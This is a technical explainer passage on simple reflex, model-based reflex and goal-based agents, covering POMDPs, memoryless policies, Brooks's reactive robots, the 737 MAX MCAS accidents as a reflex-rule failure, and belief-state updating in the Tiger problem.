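# Simple Reflex, Model-Based Reflex and Goal-Based Agents: How They Work and How Predictable and Robust They Are

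## The three agent designs and what they are compared on

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. Thermostats, chess programs, self-driving taxis and human beings all fit this definition. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organised their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* around this idea, and they classify agents by the information their programs use to choose actions. A simple reflex agent uses only its current sensor readings. A model-based reflex agent uses a stored model of the world, which it updates as new information comes in. A goal-based agent also uses such a model, together with a description of what it should achieve and a forecast of what its actions would do. The choice of design affects how well people can predict what an agent will do and how well the agent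 performs when the world differs from what its designer assumed.

Russell and Norvig (1995) explained the scheme using the example of an automated taxi in "Intelligent Agents", the second chapter of the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence*. The fourth edition (2020) still includes the scheme, with some terms changed. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, restates it to argue that "agentic AI", a popular term for autonomous systems built on language models, is often only a new label for the kinds of agents researchers have studied for decades.

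### Agent function and agent program

A percept is what an agent's sensors deliver at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything they have delivered so far. People judge an agent by a performance measure, a standard of success set from outside the agent. Russell and Norvig give the example of a cleaning robot scored on how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. The robot could score well by bringing in fresh dirt each morning and cleaning it up, so the measure should reward what the owner wants, a clean floor. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected score, given its percepts and built-in knowledge. It can still fail. Someone who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner acted rationally, because they could not have perceived any sign of the danger.

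An agent's behaviour is completely described by its agent function, f: P* → A, which maps each possible percept sequence to the action that follows it. P* is the set of all percept sequences and A is the set of actions. The agent program is the procedure inside the agent that produces those actions. For example, a calculator's square-root function pairs each positive number with its root, accurate to, say, 15 decimal places. The calculator's program could produce the same answers by looking them up in an enormous table or by running Newton's method, a loop of a few lines that repeatedly improves an initial guess.

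In this report, *architecture* means the design of an agent's program, including which information the program uses and in what order. Most writers on agents, including Botti, use the word this way, but Russell and Norvig reserve it for the hardware that runs the program.

### The table-driven agent

The most direct program would store the agent function as a table. It would record every percept, look up the whole sequence in the table and carry out the action listed there. Russell and Norvig grant that this program does what its designer wants, but explain why it cannot work in practice. For chess alone, with 35 possible moves at each of 100 turns, the table would need about 35^100 entries, a number with 155 digits. No designer could fill it in, and no agent could learn all the entries from experience. If the environment changed in a way the designer had not foreseen, the entries would be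 wrong and nothing in the program would correct them.

The table's size comes from the length of the history, as a small exercise in the same chapter shows. A cleaning robot works on a two-by-two grid. It has three on/off sensors (for bumps, for dirt and for its home square), which make eight possible percepts, and it never needs more than nine actions to finish. The table still has 8 + 8² + … + 8⁹ = 153,391,688 entries. If the designer makes the bump and home sensors unnecessary, only two percepts remain, dirt and no dirt, and the table shrinks to 1,022 entries. Practical agent programs save space in much the same way, by discarding information that makes no difference to the action, and the three designs differ in what they keep.

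### Three programs for a taxi

Suppose the car in front brakes and its brake lights come on. The taxi should brake too. A simple reflex agent does this with a condition–action rule, an instruction of the form "if this situation holds, do that". Some processing comes first, because the camera delivers pixels and the rule mentions a braking car. The program below, adapted like the two after it from *Pseudocode*, the textbook's companion collection of algorithms, runs once for each percept:

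```
situation ← INTERPRET(percept)
rule      ← first rule whose condition matches situation
action    ← the rule's action
```

The program uses the first rule that matches, so when two rules apply, their order determines which one it uses. It stores nothing from one percept to the next.

Even the braking rule can fail with this design, because a single camera image doesn't always show whether the car in front is braking. It does if the car has a central brake light. But older cars had tail lights, brake lights and turn signals in various arrangements, and a program might need the previous frame to detect two red lights coming on together. Changing lanes is a clearer example. A driver checks the rear-view mirror only from time to time, and between checks the percept is the same whether the other lane is empty or occupied, even though the two situations call for different actions. The taxi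 therefore has to store what it last saw in the mirror.

A stored picture goes out of date, and the program needs two kinds of knowledge to revise it. It needs to know how the world changes by itself: an overtaking car will usually be closer behind now than it was a moment ago. It also needs to know what its own actions do: when the taxi moves to the right-hand lane it leaves a gap in the lane it came from, and five minutes of driving north on a freeway puts it about five miles further north. Together these make up the model in a model-based reflex agent:

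```
state  ← UPDATE(state, last action, percept, model)
rule   ← first rule whose condition matches state
action ← the rule's action
```

The agent now matches its rules against the stored state, which covers things the sensors do not currently show. It chooses an action the same way as before.

At a road junction the taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and no description of the junction, however complete, settles which is right. That depends on where the passenger is going. A goal-based agent holds a description of the desired situation, such as being at the passenger's address, and works out which actions would lead to it. For this it uses the same knowledge that kept its state up to date, applied now to actions that the taxi has not yet taken. Sometimes a single action is enough. More often the program has to search through long sequences of turns:

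```
state  ← UPDATE(state, percept)
if plan is empty: plan ← SEARCH(state, goal, model)
action ← first step of plan; remove that step from plan
```

This is one of the simplest possible goal-based programs. It searches again only when its plan has run out, regardless of the percepts it has received in the meantime.

### Rain, and what it costs to change an agent

Russell and Norvig compare reflex and goal-based agents using the example of a taxi. The reflex taxi brakes when it sees brake lights because its designer worked out in advance that braking is the correct action. The goal-based taxi could reach the same action by reasoning that the car in front will slow down and that only braking will avoid a collision, which takes more computation. But when it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi can update its knowledge of how well its brakes work, and every behaviour that depends on braking changes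 accordingly. For the reflex taxi, someone has to rewrite a large number of rules. A new destination also requires new rules for the reflex taxi, because its rules about where to turn work for only one destination.

The argument holds only if the model treats brake performance as variable and the agent finds out that the road is wet, both of which the example assumes. A designer who had thought of rain could also have written reflex rules for wet roads at the start. The main advantage of the goal-based program is that it is easier to revise, because it keeps in one place a fact that the reflex program leaves implicit in many rules. This also creates a risk, because a wrong figure for the brakes will distort every decision that uses it.

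The classification sorts agents by their programs, but agents with different programs can behave identically. On a dry road behind a braking car, for example, both taxis do the same thing. In the lecture slides *Intelligent Agents*, Hahsler contrasts an old thermostat, in which a metal spring reacts to the temperature and nothing stores any state, with a smart one that estimates whether anyone is at home and how long the house will take to cool. Both may switch on the cooling at the same moment. Two agents with the same agent function will always act alike, however different they are inside, but a record of identical behaviour doesn't show that they have the same function. They may still act differently the first time it rains.

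The usual list also includes utility-based agents and learning agents. A goal only separates situations that satisfy it from those that do not, but many routes will get a passenger home, and some are quicker or safer than others. A utility-based agent has a function that assigns each situation a number, called its utility. The program can then trade speed against safety when it cannot have both, and weigh the chance of success against the importance of succeeding when no goal is certain to be achieved. It forecasts the results of actions just as a goal-based agent does, and some utility functions can be translated into a set of goals that would lead to identical decisions. A learning agent is any of these designs with an added component that changes the program based on experience. This category describes how an agent got its rules or model, so it overlaps with the others.

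### Describing the environment

Whether a program is good enough depends on its environment. An environment is observable ("accessible" in the 1995 text) if the agent's sensors reveal everything relevant to the choice of action, and partially observable if they do not. It is deterministic if the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state. It is static if it does not change while the agent is deciding what to do, and dynamic if it does. Russell and Norvig classify some familiar cases as follows.

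| Environment | Observable | Deterministic | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess without a clock | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess with a clock | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Backgammon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Poker | No | No | Yes |
| Taxi driving | No | No | No |

Chess with a clock is partly static because the board stays the same while the player thinks, but the time remaining decreases. How an environment is classified can also depend on the agent. Poker is deterministic for a player who can keep track of the order of the cards in the deck, but random for everyone else. More generally, an environment that follows strict rules can look random to an agent that sees only part of it.

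For environments that are neither observable nor deterministic, the standard mathematical description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it through a robot that has to find its way around an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it turns, and to its sensors a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction. A POMDP has six parts, written (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

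- S is the set of states the world can be in, such as the robot's possible locations.
- A is the set of actions.
- T is the transition model. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the immediate reward that the agent can expect for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, which are the agent's percepts.
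- O is the sensor model. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into T and R, that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent's task is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A goal can be expressed as a reward for reaching certain states.

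In this notation, a simple reflex agent follows a memoryless policy, which maps the current observation in Ω directly to an action in A. Kaelbling and colleagues divide their agent into a state estimator, which maintains a belief state giving a probability to each state in S, and a policy, which assigns an action to each belief state. This is the structure of a model-based reflex agent, even though planning produced the policy. The computer works through T, O and R in advance, and once the robot is moving it only updates its belief state and applies the policy. A goal-based agent plans during the task. The two designs therefore differ partly in when planning happens, and a designer can move planning from before the task to during it, or the reverse.

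Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the planner has a complete and correct model of how the world behaves. Many of the practical differences between the designs appear when the model is incomplete or wrong.

### Predictability, robustness and transparency

Praise for an agent as "reliable" can mean several things, and an agent can have one of them without the others.

Predictability is how accurately an observer with specified information can predict the agent's actions or the outcome. It depends on what the observer knows and what they are trying to predict. An engineer who has the reflex taxi's rules and its current camera image can work out its next action by hand, while a pedestrian who has neither can only guess. A passenger who knows the goal-based taxi's destination can predict with some confidence where the trip will end, but may have no idea which streets the taxi will take.

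Robustness is how well an agent's performance holds up when sensors, models or conditions differ from what the designer assumed. An agent that lacks it is fragile. An agent can be robust to one change and not to another, so a taxi that copes with rain may be useless with mud on its camera. Russell and Norvig's example of the dung beetle shows that predictable behavior isn't always robust. The beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Someone who has seen this once can predict that the beetle will do it again and leave the nest open.

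Transparency is the degree to which a person can learn from an agent's internals why it acted and what it would do in other circumstances. A goal-based program may store the forecast that led it to choose one turn over another, which helps if people can read the stored format. An agent can be predictable without being transparent, as the table-driven chess player shows. Anyone with a copy of its table could predict every move by looking it up, but the entries give no reasons for the moves, and nobody could read enough of them to learn how the agent plays.

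## Acting on the current percept alone

### The rule cycle

The smallest working example of a simple reflex agent is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. Its percept has two parts: which square it is on, and whether that square is dirty. Russell and Norvig need only three rules for the whole program:

```
if the square is dirty:  suck
else if location is A:   move right
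else if location is B:   move left
```

On each pass, the agent reduces its percept to a description such as "clean, square A" and carries out the first rule that fits. Once both squares are clean, this robot keeps moving between them until its battery runs out, because the program has no record that the job is finished.

A table of percept histories for the same robot would be far larger. With four possible percepts, there are 4^T histories of length T, or about a million after ten steps. The reflex program handles only four cases, and three rules cover them because the robot sucks up dirt whichever square it is in. A few logic gates wired between the sensors and the motors would produce the same behaviour without a stored list of rules.

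A sensible rule can still produce the wrong action if the percept leaves out something that matters or is false.

### Situations that look the same

Perceptual aliasing occurs when different situations produce the same percept. Without aliasing, a fixed rule can be as good as any agent program. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) restates the standard theorem that in a Markov decision process whose state the agent can see, at least one best policy always takes the same action in the same state, regardless of the past. Aliasing is also harmless when the same action suits all the situations that look alike. It causes errors when those situations require different actions, because a rule based only on the current percept must treat them the same. For example, the reflex taxi that cannot make out an older car's brake lights from one image would either brake continually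 or never brake.

The vacuum cleaner has the same problem if it loses its location sensor. It then has only two percepts, dirty and clean. Sucking is still right for dirty, but the designer has to pick a single action for clean. If the rule is "move left", a robot that starts on a clean square A will push against the left-hand wall forever while B stays dirty. "Move right" fails in the same way from square B. The robot gets the same percept after every attempt, so it keeps applying the same rule and cannot break the loop. Russell and Norvig write that such loops are often unavoidable for simple reflex agents in partially observable environments.

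The robot can escape the loop by choosing left or right at random whenever its square is clean. Each choice has a one-half chance of taking it to the other square, so the expected number of steps is 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2, and the chance that it is still stuck after ten steps is 1 in 1,024. Choosing at random wastes some movement and makes the robot somewhat less predictable, since even an engineer who has the program and the percept can't tell which way it will go next. A robot with a little memory would do better, because it could try the opposite direction after each move and reach the other square in at most two steps, with no randomness.

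Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out how much reward an agent can lose through aliasing, using a world with two actions and two states that produce the same percept. Action B in state 1 and action A in state 2 each earn a reward of R and move the agent to the other state. The other action in each state earns −R and leaves the agent where it is. With a discount factor γ, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

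| How the agent acts | Total discounted payoff | With R = 1, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and picks the paying action | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Always takes the same action (best case) | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |
| Flips a fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between A and B (worst case) | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |

With only one percept, a deterministic reflex agent has two possible policies, always A and always B. An agent that always takes A and starts in state 2 earns 1, moves to state 1, and then loses 1 at every step, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. If it starts in state 1, it gets −10, the lowest total possible in this world. If the alternating agent's first action is wrong, it loses 1, but every later action suits the state it is in, so its total is −1 + 9 = 8. It only has to remember its last action, which takes a single bit.

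An agent that chooses by flipping a coin can't average more than zero per step in the long run, even if the coin is weighted. If the agent takes A with probability p, its average payoff per step settles at −R(2p − 1)². An agent that favours A spends most of its time in state 1, where A loses, and one that favours B spends most of its time in state 2, where B loses. The average is highest, at zero, when p is one half.

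An agent that sees the state outperforms one following the best fixed rule by 2γR/(1 − γ), which is 18 here. This gap grows without limit as R increases, and Singh and colleagues conclude that performance cannot be relied on to decline gently as sensors get worse, because confusing just two states can cause an unlimited loss. The size of the gap partly reflects the choice of units, since multiplying R by a hundred also multiplies what the fully informed agent receives. It is more worrying that, whatever the units, the informed agent gets the best available reward at every step while the agent with a fixed rule gets the worst at every step except possibly the first.

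### How often a memoryless policy is good enough

The two-state world proves that memoryless policies can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often they do. To learn whether they fail badly on a particular problem, a designer first has to find the best memoryless policy for it.

Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The designer cannot choose the response to each percept separately, because changing one response changes where the agent goes, and so which states are likely to lie behind the other percepts. Even the best policy may be useless. In an example from Kaelbling's (1996) survey of reinforcement learning, an agent is trying to reach a printer, and every deterministic memoryless policy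 takes an infinite number of steps on average.

Finding the best policy is even harder when the agent can use its whole history. Over an unlimited future with discounting, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. This is one reason researchers kept working on memoryless policies despite the discouraging examples.

Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, tested them on a public library of benchmark problems. They expressed the search for the best memoryless policy as an integer program, a kind of optimisation problem for which good commercial software exists, and solved it for tasks lasting about 20 steps. To their surprise, the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best policy with full memory on 60% of the problems. The true optimum was often too hard to compute, so they measured the shortfall from an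 upper bound on it, and the policies may be somewhat better than the figures suggest. The results varied a great deal from one problem to the next:

| Problem | States | Percepts | Shortfall from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web advertising | 4 | 5 | 0.0% |
| Cheese maze | 11 | 7 | 8.2% |
| Small hallway | 13 | 9 | 15.4% |
| 4×5×2 grid | 39 | 4 | 47.6% |
| Tiger | 2 | 2 | 122.2% |

The grid's large shortfall is unsurprising, because 39 states share four percepts. Tiger has the largest shortfall even though it has as many percepts as states. In this problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen or open a door. Each sound is an unreliable clue, so the agent should listen several times before opening a door, but an agent without memory can't combine the clues. A shortfall above 100% means that the policy had a net loss of reward where the bound allowed a gain. The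 numbers of states and percepts are therefore a poor guide to how well a reflex agent will perform, because the reliability of each percept and the penalty for acting on a wrong one also matter.

The 60% figure has two limitations. Most of the problems in the library are tiny, with fewer than 40 states, and researchers wrote many of them to test algorithms. The policies could also use a different rule at each time step, which in effect gave the agent a clock that a simple reflex agent lacks. In the two-state world, a clock is enough for the agent to alternate between A and B, which raises its worst-case total from −10 to 8. The figure is therefore a generous estimate for an agent whose rules never change.

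The clock also helps explain a disagreement about randomness. Several groups, including Williams and Singh in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, have reported that randomised memoryless policies beat deterministic ones. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) calls randomised strategies much more powerful in practice, because randomness can partly substitute for memory. In its example, the best deterministic memoryless strategy reaches the target with probability 2/3, while a strategy that remembers past observations reaches it with certainty. Yet Cohen and Parmentier rely on a theorem that a deterministic policy is always among the best when each time step has its own rule.

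Both positions are right in their own settings. If the designer varies only the probabilities used at one step and keeps the rules for all other steps fixed, the expected total is a linear function of those probabilities. It therefore reaches its highest value at an extreme, where one action has probability 1. When a single rule has to serve for every step, changing a probability changes it at every step. The expected total is then no longer linear, and its peak can lie between the extremes, as it does at p = 1/2 in the two-state world.

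van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, choose deterministic policies because they want predictable behaviour in applications where safety is essential. Their policies, too, may change from step to step. The algorithm takes one time step at a time. For each percept it calculates how likely each hidden state is at that step, picks the action with the best expected total, and moves on to the neighbouring step, sweeping forwards and backwards through the task. No change ever lowers the expected total, and the algorithm stops when no change at a single step would raise it. The result may still fall short of the best policy, because improving it further might require changes at several steps together.

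A small random problem with 2 actions, 4 percepts and 6 steps has 2^24 (16,777,216) possible policies. The algorithm found the best one after 11 changes. On a problem with 200 states and 50 percepts, it took 0.7 seconds, while a standard method that gradually adjusts action probabilities took 516 seconds to reach the same score. The slower method could randomise, but this brought no benefit in these tests, as expected from the theorem. Van Zuijlen and Antunes think the value of randomness in general depends on the structure of the percepts.

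A designer who needs randomness can often confine it to a few percepts. *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) reports that if a percept identifies the state uniquely, the best memoryless policy can always respond to it with the same action. The vacuum cleaner without a location sensor flips a coin only when the square is clean, and it still responds to dirt the same way every time.

### Brooks's robots and Kirsh's reply

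In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that the field had exaggerated the need for stored descriptions of the world. *A History of AI* quotes his slogan, "The world is its own best model." A stored description takes time to build and can go out of date, so a robot that needs to know something can look again instead. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots made of separate "activity producers" that run in parallel. Each connects sensors directly to motors and communicates little with the others. The robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

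Genghis, the best known of these robots, was a six-legged walker weighing less than a kilogram. Two people built it in twelve weeks, using model-aeroplane servos for the legs, to support Brooks's proposal that NASA should explore planets with swarms of cheap robots instead of one expensive rover. Genghis had 12 motors and 21 sensors but no central controller. Each leg had its own small processor, and the robot walked because the legs reacted to their sensors and to one another.

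Another robot from the same laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. After Herbert drove up to a can, its arm began to reach when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped turning, and its fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them. The driving system sent no message to the arm. Herbert's position in the world replaced the stored record that another design would use to track that a can had been found and the arm should reach next.

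These robots come close to being simple reflex agents, but their modules carried a little information from one moment to the next. The modules were finite-state machines, devices that switch between a small number of internal conditions. The robots therefore show that walking and collecting cans need very little memory, but not that these tasks can be done without any.

The best-known reply is *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991). The cognitive scientist David Kirsh agreed that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning. But he doubted the much larger claim he found in Brooks's work, that some 97% of human activity is of this kind, and he tried to say where the limit lies. Looking ahead brings no advantage in a jigsaw puzzle, for example, because a player can see on the spot whether a piece fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. Kirsh concludes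 that an agent can rely on its current situation if it can identify a suitable action from perceptible cues and no such action has irreversible bad effects later.

Many everyday activities cannot be done from the current percept alone. An agent that deals with other agents often has to predict what they will do. One that takes precautions is responding to something its sensors cannot yet detect. Following a recipe or taking advice means applying information given from someone else's point of view. Kirsh adds problem solving, such as working out how much paper a parcel needs, and creative activities, such as much of language. Ordinary tasks often combine steps that need only the current percept with steps that need more. Someone making tea can pour and stir by watching the cup, but the number of cups to put out depends on how many guests are sitting in the next room.

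Kirsh's examples contain two different objections. The guests in the next room are a case of missing information, which no rule that uses only the current percept can make up for. The objection about looking ahead is weaker, because if the percept reveals the whole state, the theorem on fixed policies guarantees that some set of rules gives the best action everywhere, even with traps and dead ends. A designer or a planning program would still have to find those rules in advance, and for a game like chess the full set would be too large to write down. This second objection is therefore about the work of writing the rules, and it doesn't settle what an agent could do once it had them.

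Later opinion of Brooks's programme is divided along similar lines. In *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, Müller (2007) thought it looked promising for intelligent agents in general but not for conscious ones, and so not for human-like AI.

### Built-in assumptions

Rules that use only a few cues need little computation because they make assumptions about the rest of the world. Kirsh describes a robot that might recognise doors by two features, a top right corner and a bottom left corner in the proper relation. This works as long as the robot stays upright and nobody installs a different kind of door. Russell and Norvig mention a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, where the lighting never changes and all the parts are of a certain kind. People keep the assumptions true in such places, and a reflex agent can work well there for years.

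Their example of an assumption that fails is the dung beetle, which goes through the motions of plugging its nest even after losing its ball of dung. Evolution built into the beetle's behaviour the assumption that the ball would still be there. The beetle carries out a fixed sequence of movements whether or not it is holding anything. A simple reflex agent, which the beetle is often taken for, would act on its current percept and respond to the missing ball. Herbert's hand would have handled the same accident better, because its fingers would have stayed open with no can to break the beam.

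Checking the percept at every step protects an agent only if the percept is true. The original Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. Boeing added it because the large engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In outline, MCAS followed one rule: if the angle of attack is above a threshold, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

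On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and mechanics had installed it the day before. When the crew raised the flaps, all the rule's conditions held, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots used their trim switches to bring it back up. Five seconds after they released the switches, the conditions still held, and MCAS acted again. This cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

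On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's accident investigators reported that the left-hand sensor had jumped to about 75 degrees while the right-hand one showed about 15, and they blamed an electrical fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board disagreed and concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. Either way, MCAS received a false reading and could not detect the error, although an airliner climbing normally could not have been flying at such an angle.

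The repeated activations have the same structure as the vacuum cleaner's loop, in which an unchanging percept keeps triggering the same rule. With a working sensor, MCAS would have stopped by itself, because pushing the nose down lowers the angle of attack until the condition no longer holds. But the faulty sensor's reading stayed high however far the nose went down. The vacuum cleaner wasted electricity by acting on a true but incomplete percept, whereas MCAS acted on a false one, and each response made the situation more dangerous.

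MCAS fits the definition of a simple reflex agent closely but not perfectly. It applied a fixed rule to current readings and had no model of the aircraft to check them against. But it kept a little internal state, including the five-second timer that started when the pilots stopped trimming. That state recorded recent commands to the stabiliser and carried no information about whether the nose was really too high. MCAS was also only one part of an aircraft with two pilots, who could switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, and that crew used the cut-out switches and landed safely.

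The reflex design was therefore not the only cause of the accidents. The Indonesian report lists several contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor, mistaken assumptions about how crews would respond, and pilots' manuals that did not describe MCAS. A more elaborate program that relied on the same sensor could have made the same error.

The US Federal Aviation Administration approved revised software in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from the two sensors, and if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees it stays off for the rest of the flight. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it moves the stabiliser only as far as the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. Comparing the sensors gives the rule a better percept. The system also has to store information about what has already happened so that it can act only once or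 stay off until landing.

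## Keeping track of what the sensors do not show

The revised MCAS stores a few facts about its own past actions, while a model-based reflex agent stores an estimate of the state of the world. If the percepts are unreliable, the most complete estimate is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. Probability theory determines how to update these probabilities after each action and percept.

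### Prediction and correction

The update has two steps, which together make up the Bayes filter. Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and receives percept o. It first uses the transition model to predict what the action has done, ignoring the new percept. It then uses the sensor model to correct the prediction:

```
prediction:  p(s′)  = Σ_s T(s, a, s′) · b(s)
correction:  b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · p(s′) / N
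```

The predicted probability of a state s′ is a sum over all the states s the world might have been in. Each term is the probability that the world was in s times the probability that the action leads from s to s′. The correction multiplies this sum by the probability that s′ would produce the percept the agent received. Dividing by N, the total of these products over all states s′, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

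Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, which the robot recognises when it gets there, and the other three squares look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1. If the robot runs into the end of the corridor, it stays where it is. At first the robot is equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4.

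| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after moving east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Correction: no goal in view | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second move east, still no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The robot has received the same percept twice, and that percept fits three of the four squares. Yet it can be about 74% sure it is at the eastern end, because a robot that started in square 1 or 2 would probably have reached the goal by now.

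### The Tiger problem

In Cohen and Parmentier's tests, memoryless policies did worst on the Tiger benchmark. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, the agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After it opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind one of the two doors at random.

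Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged and only the correction matters. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. If it hears the tiger on the left, the probability becomes

(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85,

and a second sound from the left raises it to

(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

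When the tiger is on the left with probability p, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100.

| Sounds heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, right | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left, left | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| Left, left, left | 0.995 | +9.4 |

An agent with only one action left should compare these values with the −1 it would get for listening. Opening the door is better only if p is above 0.9, so the agent should open it after two agreeing sounds but not after just one. The threshold is high because the penalty for a mistake is ten times the reward for a success.

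Each sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. The odds therefore depend only on how many more sounds have come from one side than the other, not on their order or total number. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best policy for a game that goes on indefinitely with discounted rewards, which is to listen until one side is two sounds ahead and then open the other door. If the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, it has to wait for a lead of five, so a worse sensor requires a larger memory.

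The counting agent is a very small model-based reflex agent whose internal state is a counter. Its rules refer only to that counter. The rule is correct only if the 85% figure is accurate.

### Why the belief state is enough, and what it costs

Suppose one agent has heard "left" and another has heard "left, right, left". Both should assign a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and the second agent gains nothing by remembering the extra sounds. In a POMDP, the past affects the future only through the current state, so once an agent has the correct probability for each state, the rest of its history cannot improve its forecasts of future percepts or rewards. Statisticians call such a set of probabilities a sufficient statistic for the history.

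A POMDP is therefore equivalent to a fully observable problem whose states are beliefs. As with agents that see the whole state, a fixed rule can be as good as any agent program, provided that it responds to the belief instead of the current percept. The reward for an action is the average of its rewards in the possible states, weighted by the probability that the belief gives each state. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks strange, since the agent seems to earn a reward just for believing that it is in a good state. The calculation is sound when the filter's models are correct, because the belief then gives each state its true probability. If the models are wrong, the agent may expect rewards that it will not receive.

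Updating a belief takes little work, at most about |S|² multiplications per step for a world with |S| states. Finding the best action for each belief is the hard part. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete for a task with a fixed number of steps, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Such problems are even less likely than NP-complete problems to have fast algorithms. The paper also showed that, even with unlimited computation in advance, an agent most likely cannot act optimally in every such problem using only moderate time and memory once the task has begun. This limit applies directly to model-based reflex agents, which rely on planning done beforehand.

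A planner that works with histories has too many to consider. Tiger has three actions and two percepts, which makes 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, possible histories over 20 steps. A planner that works with beliefs can lay a grid over them and solve the problem at each grid point, but the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of states. In 1998, Kaelbling and colleagues found that their own exact algorithm, which was faster in practice than its predecessors, became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 percepts. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) explain in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that finding an approximate answer guaranteed to be within a fixed distance of the best is also PSPACE-hard. But these results concern the worst cases, and many practical problems are easier.

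### Cheaper substitutes

Designers usually replace the exact belief with something smaller. The simplest choice is the single most probable state. The agent then treats that state as certain, so it has no reason to gather information. In Tiger, such an agent would open a door after the first sound, at an average loss of 6.5. It would also handle later sounds badly, because it stores the same guess, "the tiger is on the left", after one sound as after three. Two contrary sounds should overturn that guess if it rests on one sound, but not if it rests on three. Kaelbling and colleagues accept that a best guess is sometimes adequate. But a lost robot should ask for directions or look for a landmark, and it can do so only if its internal state records that it is lost.

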